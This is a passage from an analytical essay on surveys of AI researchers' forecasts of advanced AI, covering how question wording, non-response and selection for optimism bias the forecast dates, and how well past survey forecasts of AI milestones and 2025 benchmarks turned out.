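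0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

so they should say 36%, although they think rapid progress has only a 23% chance.

The best answer to the question about shares also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the same respondent expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. Under a rule that penalises squared errors, which LEAP used, the best forecast is the average weighted by the respondent's probability of rapid progress, about 35%. Under a rule that penalises absolute errors, it is 20%, the share in the more likely case. Few people would do this arithmetic in the middle of a long questionnaire, and titotal suspects that many gave their probability of rapid progress instead. The question ran to three and a half pages and did not end with a reminder of what respondents were supposed to forecast. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading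 it.

The institute asked indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress has been rapid, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score. The panel's votes can simply be counted. Ezra Karger, who works on the panel, argued that the question also gets useful answers from stubborn respondents, since someone who will call any outcome "rapid" can still predict what their colleagues will say. titotal replied that a single number doesn't show whether it reflects a respondent's view of AI or their view of the panel. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and someone who thinks the panelists vote at random might both answer 50%.

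By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. According to a comment on its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed the wording there too. Karger maintained that the report's main findings didn't depend on this one item out of 18, and titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest. The new wording is accurate, but it doesn't show what respondents thought they were answering. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a separate question about the panel for scoring.

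Bouchard's first objection, which the correction doesn't address, was that the options may have led respondents to take a good deal of progress for granted. Even the slow scenario, the lowest of the three, includes household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, and AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors answered that "best match" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Bouchard replied that one version of a question can't show how much its options influence people. To find out, the institute would have to give a random part of the panel a set of scenarios that begins with almost no progress. The author said LEAP was running experiments on framing and would publish the results.

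### What to do with answers that depend on the wording

Adamczewski would combine the answers to both wordings into one number. He argues that scientists always aggregate things that are partly alike, and that Grace and colleagues already do so when they merge the two answer formats. He also thinks that separate dates encourage selective quotation. To check, he looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Thirteen reported neither the HLMI date nor the FAOL date, six reported only the HLMI date, and one reported both.

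The sample is small, but if writers had picked a date at random, the chance that all six would choose HLMI is 1 in 64. They may have chosen it simply because HLMI comes first in the paper's abstract and sounds more like AGI, the term most readers know. News coverage can also make HLMI more prominent, as when VentureBeat put the HLMI date in its headline and left FAOL for the body of the article. Someone who follows the subject through citations will mostly learn that researchers expect machines to beat people at everything by the middle of this century, and rarely that the same survey put the automation of all jobs in the 22nd century.

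Averaging over wordings would stop writers from choosing one wording's answer over another's, but it does less for accuracy than averaging over people. It works if the effects of different wordings are unrelated and tend to cancel out, which is less likely with only two wordings. The standard error of an average of two numbers is half the gap between them. That is 8.5 years for the two answer formats and almost 35 years for HLMI and FAOL in 2023, however many people answered. Both figures are very rough because each comes from only two cases, and the wordings were not a random sample of all the possible ones.

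The result also depends on the type of average. Waits of 24 and 93 years have an ordinary mean of about 58 years, which gives a date of 2081. Their geometric mean is about 47 years, which gives 2070. The gap is much larger for the Karger figures: the ordinary mean of 1 in 20 and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000. Anyone combining those two answers has to decide which scale is right, and that decision changes the result by a factor of more than 400.

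A more sceptical reading is that researchers don't have a settled belief to measure. Adamczewski mentions in a footnote that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", given how much it depends on the question. On this view, a researcher who has never worked out when HLMI will arrive makes up an answer from whatever the form brings to mind. It would then be a mistake to look for a "real" opinion behind the answers, or to describe all of the spread as disagreement, because some of it arises only because people saw different forms.

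For exact dates, the odds of 1 to 1 and 49 to 1 against are good evidence for this reading, but it is less convincing for changes over time. If each wording shifts answers by a similar amount in every round, comparing rounds cancels the shift. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and Grace and colleagues found both changes too large to be explained by chance among respondents who named years. Both moved earlier again in the next round, so the title of AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, holds for either question. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the HLMI date hardly moved while the FAOL date moved much later, so either question alone would have given the wrong idea of how opinion was changing.

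Some of ESPAI's other results barely change with the wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in three ways. One version had no conditions, one was limited to the next 100 years and one was limited to a loss of control over AI. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. Grace takes this as a sign that the result is robust. It may be, but adding a time limit or a particular cause ought to lower the probability somewhat, so similar answers could also mean that respondents paid little attention to the conditions. All three versions also asked for percentages, so their agreement can't rule out an effect like the one Karger and colleagues found.

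It is more cautious to print the results for each wording side by side and treat the gap between them as the minimum uncertainty, because the organisers tried only a few wordings and a new one could give a date outside the range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* partly does this. It quotes the HLMI date of 2047 and then warns that other framings give substantially different results. Adamczewski's objection still applies, because readers who see two dates can pick the one they like, though putting both dates in the same sentence can make that harder.

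Reporting both answers also shows which claims depend on the wording. In the 2023 results, HLMI reaches a 10% chance in 2027 and FAOL in 2037, so it is true for both questions that researchers see at least a 10% chance by 2037, but only for HLMI that they think it more likely than not by 2050. In the latest round, the 50% date ranges from 2042 to 2098, and this range doesn't account for any error that both groups share.

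## Who answers, and which errors they share

Most researchers invited to take the ESPAI don't reply. If those who do reply hold different views from the rest, the results will have non-response bias and won't accurately reflect what AI researchers think. AI researchers as a group may also expect AGI too early or too late, and more replies wouldn't correct that error.

### How many people reply

ESPAI's response rate has fallen in every round. Portfolio reports that the 2024 round drew 2,052 replies from 19,874 addresses. AI Impacts compares ESPAI with a survey of AI researchers that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025, which was about 50% larger than the 2023 ESPAI but had a much lower response rate.

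| Survey | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2,052 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | about 4,250 | 4% |

The drop in the response rate from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 may be a little smaller than it looks, because the 2023 rate excludes 1,607 addresses that bounced or failed. Including them would lower it to 14%. The 10% figure may also differ from the response rate among the researchers the organisers meant to reach. Removing people invited by mistake cut the 2024 replies by 23%, to 1,580, and the same mistake presumably affected many of the addresses that never replied.

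These rates are not unusual for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and the predicted rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%.

A low response rate matters less than people tend to think, and a slightly higher one helps less. Let r be the response rate, R the average date that respondents give, and N the average date that everyone else would have given. The average for all invited researchers is rR + (1 − r)N, so the survey misses it by

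R − [rR + (1 − r)N] = (1 − r)(R − N)

If the people who didn't reply would have given dates 10 years later on average than those who did, the survey's average date is 7.9 years too early at a response rate of 21%, 8.5 years at 15%, 9 years at 10% and 9.6 years at 4%. If the two groups hold the same views, the bias is zero at any of these rates. The size of the bias at these rates therefore depends mostly on the difference between the two groups' average dates, which nobody can observe directly.

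### What ESPAI does about it

The organisers try to give people reasons to reply that are unrelated to their opinions. In 2023, they first offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders.

The invitation is vague for the same reason. The invitation matters a great deal, because about 97% of non-respondents in 2023 never opened the survey and had seen at most the emails. About 18,460 invitations reached a working address that year, but only 3,270 people opened the survey, and 492 of them left without answering anything.

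Grace and colleagues also looked for differences between the people who replied and those who didn't. They looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, chosen at random.

- People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invited researcher.
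- People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average.

Uneven participation biases the HLMI date only if the groups also expect different dates. Region is the clearest case. In 2023, respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about 39% of the respondents whose region was known. If they replied at 84% of the average rate, they should have made up about 46%. Giving them their full weight would move the average by 7 percentage points of an 11-year gap, or about 0.8 years earlier. (This is approximate, partly because the response rates concern people in Asia and the 11-year gap concerns people who studied there.)

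The effect of gender must also be small, because only about one in ten of the researchers are women. Even if women expected HLMI 20 years later than men, correcting for their lower participation would move the average by less than a year. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gap in participation in 2019, when men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents.

Researchers' citation counts had no significant effect on the HLMI dates they gave, but this is weak evidence that senior researchers agree with the rest. The comparison used only 229 people, in four groups of 53 to 63. If dates within each group have a standard deviation of 30 years, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 5 or 6 years, so the comparison could easily miss a real gap of 8 years.

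### Risk answers and timeline answers

Most of the published checks test whether people worried about human extinction are more likely to take the survey. They do this well, but several provide little evidence about timelines.

The vague invitation doesn't mention the questions about extinction, but it does mention AI progress, the subject of the timeline questions. A researcher who thinks AI is moving fast may find it more interesting than one who expects the field to stall. In 2022 the organisers tried different logos and affiliations to test whether links to the AI-safety community attracted people, and found no systematic difference in response rates. That test couldn't show whether the topic itself attracts people who expect rapid progress.

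The strongest check on the risk answers compares respondents by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. AI Impacts argues that people who have hardly thought about a danger can't have taken the survey because of it. Its FAQ applies this check to the extinction answers but not to the HLMI dates.

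On a similar question about timing, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. If they expected HLMI 10 years earlier than the rest, leaving that group out would move the average by less than a year. But people can be generally optimistic about their own field without having thought much about HLMI, and this question doesn't measure that optimism.

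Unfinished surveys, skipped questions and discarded answers can also bias the results, though not by much. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey. The question they skipped most often was a timeline question, which asked how many years it would take for the job of AI researcher to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being automatable, and 90% of those who saw it answered. The organisers discarded 7.6% of the 17,793 timeline answers, mostly because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time. They discarded only two answers to the extinction questions.

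When the survey grew from two venues to six in 2023, researchers from the four new venues gave an HLMI date within about three months of that given by researchers from the original two. The two groups' FAOL dates differed by about six years, which is small compared with the variation in those answers. The choice among leading AI venues therefore seems to matter little for timelines, although all six draw on the same profession.

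A better estimate of R − N would need answers from people who normally decline. AI Impacts suggests paying some of them much more than $50 and measuring the effect. One critic of the survey proposed inviting a random 4,000 researchers and offering each $100. If 35% accepted, the payments would total $140,000, about the same as 2,778 payments of $50. The survey would get half as many replies, but the multiplier (1 − r) would fall from 0.85 to 0.65. The lower multiplier would be worth the lost replies, because random error is already small with this many respondents.

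### Selection for optimism

People who think a problem is hopeless rarely spend a career on it. Some students who expect little from AI choose another subject, and some researchers who lose confidence in it leave the field. Those who remain may be more optimistic than equally well-informed people outside the field.

In 2015, AI Impacts guessed that this effect was about two decades, which would require optimists to be much more likely than pessimists to enter AI. Suppose equally informed students' HLMI dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 years. If only the more optimistic half went into AI, the field's average date would be 24 years earlier than the average for all the students. If optimists outnumbered pessimists in the field by three to one, the difference would be 12 years. A bias of two decades would therefore require nearly all the pessimists to stay out of AI,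 unless opinions varied more widely than in this example.

The guess is also hard to apply to recent surveys. In 2015, surveys typically put human-level AI about 30 years away. The 2024 respondents put HLMI 18 years from the survey, so adding 20 years would more than double the wait.

Selection for optimism about AGI is probably stronger in some parts of the field than others. Someone who publishes at NeurIPS may work on medical images and have no hopes for AGI, whereas someone who calls themselves an AGI researcher usually chose the work expecting it to succeed. Armstrong's recount of old predictions is consistent with this. AGI researchers expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years twice as often as other AI researchers did. But the same difference would appear if AGI researchers simply knew more about the subject.

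### Surveys and volunteers

Public predictions also tend to overrepresent people who expect AGI soon. Someone who expects it in five years has a reason to write an essay or give an interview, while someone who expects it in 150 years has little to say and a small audience. Survey organizers invite both and pay them the same. AI Impacts guessed that this difference makes recorded public statements less than a decade more optimistic than survey answers, in addition to any effect of selection for optimism.

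A recent series of interviews shows how the filter works. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, recorded 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies talking about the dangers of superintelligence and has published 12 of the interviews. According to the Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, the makers acknowledge that their sample is not representative, because they approached people through their own contacts, those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee put the chance of human extinction at about half, compared with a median of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment in the 2024 ESPAI. These answers concern risk rather than dates, but relying on volunteers could distort a collection of public timelines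 in the same way.

### Different groups, different dates

Surveying a different group can change the results far more than any correction for non-response within ESPAI. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, all leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers.

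| Group and date of survey | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at six AI venues (ESPAI), December 2024 | Every occupation automatable (FAOL) | 2098 |
| Authors at six AI venues (ESPAI), December 2024 | Every task (HLMI) | 2042 |
| 59 AI-safety leaders, February 2026 | More than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy automatable | 2033 |
| 103 researchers polled by Cybernews, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 |

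The last row is a rough conversion. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed. Playtech reports that another 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, so the middle answer falls in the three-to-five-year range.

The table mixes differences between groups with differences in wording and timing. The safety leaders answered 14 months after the ESPAI respondents, and their question was about automating most jobs rather than all. Still, their definition takes much of its wording from FAOL, including the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the closest ESPAI counterpart to their date is 2098, which is 65 years later. The last 10% of jobs and 14 months of news seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

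The safety leaders also agreed far more than ESPAI's respondents do. The middle half of their dates ran from 2031 to 2036, and nobody named a year after 2045. That agreement is poor evidence of accuracy, because people who think AGI is a century away have little reason to work on its dangers or attend such a summit. Leaving such people out makes the group's average date earlier and narrows its spread.

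The safety leaders may still be right. Many of them have spent years on this question, unlike the typical ESPAI respondent. The survey can't show how much their answers reflect what they know and how much they reflect what led them to the field.

### Errors that whole regions share

Respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those educated in North America in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the Asian group expected HLMI in 30 years and the North American group in 74. These regional figures are imprecise because only 259 people answered the HLMI question that year.

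If the two 2016 figures are read as best guesses, at least one was off by 22 years or more, and averaging answers within a region can't remove that error. Nobody has shown what causes the difference. Possible causes include public attitudes to technology, the research topics common in each region and how respondents read an English questionnaire.

A survey can reveal an error like this only when one group makes it and another doesn't. Comparing answers won't reveal an error that researchers in Beijing, Paris and Boston all share, and such errors are likely because researchers everywhere rely on the same papers, benchmarks and models.

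Researchers also influence one another directly. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested how such influence affects estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy. Each student answered every question five times in a row and earned money for accurate answers. Between rounds, the students saw either none of the others' answers, the group's average, or all 12 individual answers, depending on the question.

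When students saw the others' answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's average didn't become consistently more accurate. The true value was more likely to end up at the edge of the group's range or outside it, and the students became more confident. They shared some error even before they saw each other's answers. Their median first guess for the length of the border was 300 kilometres, and the true length is 734.

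The students could exchange only numbers, while AI researchers also exchange evidence and arguments, which can correct mistakes as well as spread them. But ESPAI respondents can also see other people's estimates, much as the students could. The 2023 invitation included links to past rounds, and the 2016 results were among the most widely discussed research of the following year, so some respondents will have known the earlier aggregate before giving their own date. The organisers could measure the effect by leaving the links out of a random half of the invitations.

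### Which way the answers lean

Selection for optimism suggests that ESPAI's dates are too early, but the survey also misses many people at the companies that build the most advanced AI models, which may make its dates too late. Portfolio reports that the organisers think the 2024 sample probably has too few of these researchers, because the companies have published less and less at the six venues where ESPAI finds its names. Comparing respondents with non-respondents can't detect this gap, because someone who no longer publishes at those venues isn't invited and so belongs to neither group.

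These researchers would probably give earlier dates, although the evidence is indirect. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Optimism may explain part of the difference, since those executives have money and reputations at stake and their staff have chosen to work on AGI, but both groups also see results months before anyone else.

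Adding the missing staff to the survey would hardly change the average. If they made up 5% of all AI researchers and gave dates 20 years earlier than the rest, including them would make the average one year earlier. Their absence matters more if they know something that the other 95% don't. Nearly everyone in the survey would then be missing the same information, and the average could be too late by much more than a year.

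We can't tell from who answered whether the combined forecast is too early or too late. Only forecasts whose dates have passed can show which way researchers have tended to err. Applying the 2015 guess about optimism in full would move the 2024 HLMI date from 2042 to 2062. Accounting for unpublished progress at the companies would make the date earlier, by an amount that nobody outside them can estimate.

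## How past survey forecasts turned out

It is too early to judge the accuracy of HLMI forecasts. In the 2016 round of ESPAI, the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. HLMI did not arrive by then, but we learn very little from that, because this outcome was likely whether the right probability was 1%, 10% or 30%. The 50% date from that round, 2061, is still 35 years away.

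The accuracy of AGI forecasts can only be judged indirectly, from forecasts of other things. Since 2016, ESPAI's questionnaire has included narrower tasks, and AI systems can now do some of them. Other organisations have collected forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and similar quantities about a year ahead, and the outcomes of many of these are now known.

### The 2016 milestones

In a June 2023 article for the magazine Asterisk, the writer Scott Alexander reviewed the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones. He compared the year by which the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of reaching each milestone with the year an AI system first did so. By his count, respondents had placed six milestones too early and six too late, which is what we should hope for from 50% dates. He judged their dates for winning the World Series of Poker (2019) and writing a good high-school history essay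 (2023) exactly right.

Only one milestone fell outside the respondents' range. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, and it hadn't. The range runs from the date respondents gave for a 10% chance to the date they gave for a 90% chance, so it should contain the outcome 80% of the time, though Alexander calls it a 90% confidence interval. With a dozen milestones, two or three misses would have been normal.

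Sixteen milestones, half the list, were unmet but couldn't count as late because their forecast dates hadn't passed. All six milestones that arrived early had a forecast date of 2026. It is fairer to take all 15 milestones with that date and work out how many AI should have reached by mid-2023. If the chance of success is the same every year, an event with a 50% chance of happening within ten years has about a 38% chance of happening within the first 6.8. That works out to five or six of the 15, and AI had reached six, so the 2016 medians did well on this group.

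### The 2022 answers to the same questions

The next survey round makes that success look more like luck. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked about the same 32 milestones in the same words. By the time Alexander checked, nine had arrived, all earlier than the median respondent expected. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

A check made within a year of a survey can only find early arrivals, so finding that all nine were early is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. But eight of the 32 milestones arrived before their 10% dates, when at most about three should have if those dates had been right.

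Some of the nine milestones had already been met before the 2022 survey. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat a group of players that included a World Series of Poker champion, and all three people who judged the milestones agreed that this one was met. The 2022 respondents predicted it for 2027. They predicted 2025 for two milestones met in 2021, grouping unfamiliar images and writing simple Python code.

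Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so read the question as asking about something harder. Alexander tests this explanation with five milestones that no system had reached when the survey closed in August 2022. ChatGPT, released that November, met all five in the judges' opinion. The right answer was therefore a few months, but the respondents' median forecasts were five, four, five, ten and nine years.

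They were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would become able to do the tasks. The correlation between the order they expected and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. The task they expected first was again Angry Birds.

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for the task's difficulty. In 2016 they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, middling ones five to ten and hard ones about fifty, and in 2022 they did much the same. If AI first manages a task in 2023, someone who always says "six years" will look perceptive if asked in 2016 or 2017 but badly informed if asked in 2022. The 2016 results can't rule this out, because in a single survey a habitual answer can give the same date as one based on real knowledge.

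### How grading changes the score

Alexander admits that judging when AI first did something is hard and subjective. His totals don't quite match the dates he printed, which show six milestones arriving early, two on time and eight late. Five of the late ones had still not arrived. The other three arrived within a year of the forecast date, so he may have counted some of them as on time.

He also lists two AI milestones, reconstructing a scene from video and transcribing accented speech, as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey but not in his table for the 2022 survey.

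A larger problem is the word "feasible". Grace and colleagues told respondents that a task is feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but it may come a year or more after the task became feasible. Without a demonstration, we can't tell whether the task is too hard or no well-funded laboratory has tried it. Angry Birds, the one clear miss of the 2016 survey, may count as a miss only because the leading laboratories had other priorities.

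The table applies different gradings to the 2016 forecasts.

| Grading | Earlier than forecast | On time | Later than forecast, or overdue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates as printed | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Video and speech milestones not yet met | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Each success feasible a year before its demonstration | 9 | 2 | 5 |

The same forecasts look too optimistic by two to one under one grading method and too pessimistic by almost as much under another.

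Some disputes come from the wording of a single task. The Python milestone requires a system to write an algorithm such as quicksort when it "is given only" a specification and some examples. A language model trained on public code, which contains many copies of quicksort, passes if "given" refers only to the request but fails if it also covers the training data.

A disputed grade matters less when the forecaster was unsure. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happened. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event didn't happen and 0.81 if it did. Changing the grade on one 10% forecast among 32 milestones moves the average score by 0.025, a tenth of the score from answering 50% throughout. Two or three disputed grades could therefore make a mediocre record look decent.

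### Tasks from the 2023 survey

The 2023 round kept the 32 old tasks, including those that AI had already done, and added seven. Grace and colleagues report that for 33 of the 39 tasks, the aggregate forecast was at least a 50% chance that AI could do the task within ten years. The tasks respondents expected to take longer included replicating a machine-learning paper and writing a new one.

| Task in the 2023 survey | Year with a 50% chance | Status by late 2026 |
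|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | By 2033 | Met in 2019 |
| Write simple Python code from a specification | By 2033 | Met in 2021, on the lenient reading of "given" |
| Write a high-grade history essay | By 2033 | Met in 2023 |
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | By 2028 | Plausibly met, on companies' own accounts |
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Plausibly met, on companies' own accounts |
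| Replicate a machine-learning paper | After 2033 | Unsettled |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper | After 2033 | Partly met, on one company's account |

The grades in the first three rows are Alexander's. For the other four, the evidence is indirect and comes from AI companies' statements about their own work, which no outsider has verified. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects such statements. The AI company Anthropic says its model Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. It also says that in over 90% of its AI research and development, AI does at least large parts of the work under close human direction.

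The survey's condition is stricter. For fine-tuning, a system must do the task from a one-sentence description, with no further human help. A company where people direct the agents closely could report very high automation without meeting that condition. The share of work that Claude "leads" is a more relevant figure. Anthropic estimates that it rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

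The closest match to the survey's paper-writing task is an Anthropic project in which, according to the company, AI agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. The task allows a person to supply the research question, so setting the direction wouldn't disqualify the project. But the task also requires a paper good enough for a leading conference. If an independent test confirmed that AI can write such a paper, the 2023 forecast would have been at least seven years too late.

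None of these dates has passed, so we can identify forecasts that were too late but can't yet identify any that were too early. Even if the forecasts are good, we should expect AI to do some tasks ahead of their dates. By the same reasoning as before, a task with an even chance of being done within five years has about a 34% chance of being done within three. If AI has done about a third of the tasks dated to 2028, that is consistent with good forecasts, but if it has done nearly all of them, the respondents were too cautious.

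### Forecasts for 2025

One-year forecasts of published numbers can be graded with little dispute. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they differed greatly from ESPAI's respondents.

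The starting values in the table's first, second and fifth rows include o3, an OpenAI model announced while people were still answering the survey. The last column gives the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the outcome.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
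| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

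On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points, compared with 30 for a forecast of no progress. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error on that benchmark. The share of ranges in that row is probably based on the older figure.

The forecasters did worse on events outside the benchmarks. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, 65% for autonomous behaviour risk, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for those answers is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time.

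The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The questionnaire supplied a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated number accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from growth that few people expected, so respondents shared both errors.

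Across all seven questions, 77.5% of respondents' ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. If respondents had erred independently, the share for each question would have stayed within a few points of 80%. Instead, it varied from 58% for revenue to 87% for software repairs, so respondents tended to be wrong on the same questions.

In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the longest software task that any AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record then was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3 among the public and 3.5 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on other subjects. On 8 May, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already above the public's median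 and close to the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

### The median and the people behind it

These results show how far the aggregate forecast was from the outcome. The case for surveys is that the aggregate is more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is less evidence about that. Alexander graded only medians. Epoch AI compared the median with the outcomes and the forecasters with one another, but didn't say where the median would have ranked among them.

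On any single question, the median forecast does at least as well as half of the forecasters. If the outcome is above the median, none of the forecasters who answered at or below the median can be closer to the outcome than the median is, and they make up at least half of the group. If the outcome is below the median, the same is true of those who answered at or above it. The mean has no such guarantee, and it has sometimes done worse than most of the forecasters.

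The number of forecasters the median beats depends on the question. For FrontierMath, the median was 40%, and only answers between 40% and 41.4% would have been closer to the result, so the median must have beaten or tied with nearly everyone. For revenue, any answer between $16 billion and $44.8 billion was closer than the median, and close to half of the forecasters may have given one.

The FrontierMath result also shows that a median can be accurate when few individual forecasts are. The release of o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from before the release was about 30% below the outcome, and the median from afterwards was about 10% above it. The combined median was almost exact because the two groups erred in opposite directions. If more people had answered after the release, it would have been too high.

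Over many questions, the median should rank well among individual forecasters, because a person who beats it on one question often does worse on the next. We can't say how well it ranks in ESPAI, since each respondent gives dates for only four tasks, and for most people no more than one or two of those have resolved. But Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised answers, so someone could compare the individuals' average score with the aggregate's score on each task.

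Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy, gives some indirect evidence. It combines their forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records. Asterisk cites an analysis of 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions in which the combined forecasts clearly beat a simple formula based on past frequencies. The advantage was about 70% as large on the 56 questions about AI, perhaps because those questions were harder or because the forecasters knew less about AI.

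### What the revisions between rounds show

We can also judge forecasters before the predicted event happens by how their forecasts change. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, another 13 years earlier by 2023, and another five years earlier in the 2024 round.

A well-informed forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. Suppose someone expects news within a year that will set their probability of HLMI by 2060 at either 60% or 40%, and thinks the good news has a 70% chance. Their probability today should already be

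0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

If they say 50% instead, they are ignoring something they know. In general, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Revisions can be large, but the possible increases and decreases, weighted the same way, should cancel out.

Each year that passes without the event rules out the earliest dates in a forecast, which moves the 50% date later even without any other news. A gamma curve fitted to the 2016 survey's 10% and 50% dates gives HLMI about a 6% chance of arriving by 2022. Removing those years moves the 50% date from 2061 to about 2065. The 2022 respondents said 2060, so their nearly unchanged date reflects a small shift toward expecting faster progress.

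Forecasters can keep saying that AI is 30 years away, as in the old joke, without making a mistake. If an event has the same chance of happening every year, its 50% date stays the same number of years ahead until it happens. Alexander found that the forecast dates for the 2016 milestones moved later by a median of three years in the six years between surveys. He reads this as halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years ahead. Some of that movement is legitimate for tasks that AI hadn't yet done, but not for poker, where the date moved from 2019 to 2027 after AI had already won.

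The 13-year shift in 2023 is consistent with how forecasts for narrower tasks turned out. The 2022 respondents had expected five of ChatGPT's new abilities to take four to ten years, but they arrived within months. People who learn that their forecasts for five tasks were too late have a reason to bring other dates forward. AI Impacts noted that the date for automating the job of AI researcher moved by 25 years in the same survey round.

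If a forecast keeps moving in the same direction, the forecasters are probably reacting too little to new evidence each time. A reader who used this pattern in 2023 to predict an earlier HLMI date in the next survey would have been right. Someone who trusts the pattern now could subtract a few years from the last round's date of 2042.

But three moves are very little evidence for this. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go earlier one time in eight. If forecasters were sluggish and their dates moved earlier 80% of the time, all three would go earlier about half the time, so the HLMI series favours sluggishness by about 4 to 1. The FAOL date, from the other main question in the same survey, moved later once and then earlier twice. That sequence is almost equally likely under both assumptions, so it favours neither.

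Even a perfect forecaster might revise a date in one direction more often than the other. Someone might see a 90% chance that steady progress will bring their forecast one year closer and a 10% chance that an obstacle will push it back by nine. The average expected revision is zero, but most revisions would bring the date closer. Each round of ESPAI also has mostly different respondents. About 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016, so some of the movement between rounds comes from the change in respondents rather than from people changing their minds.

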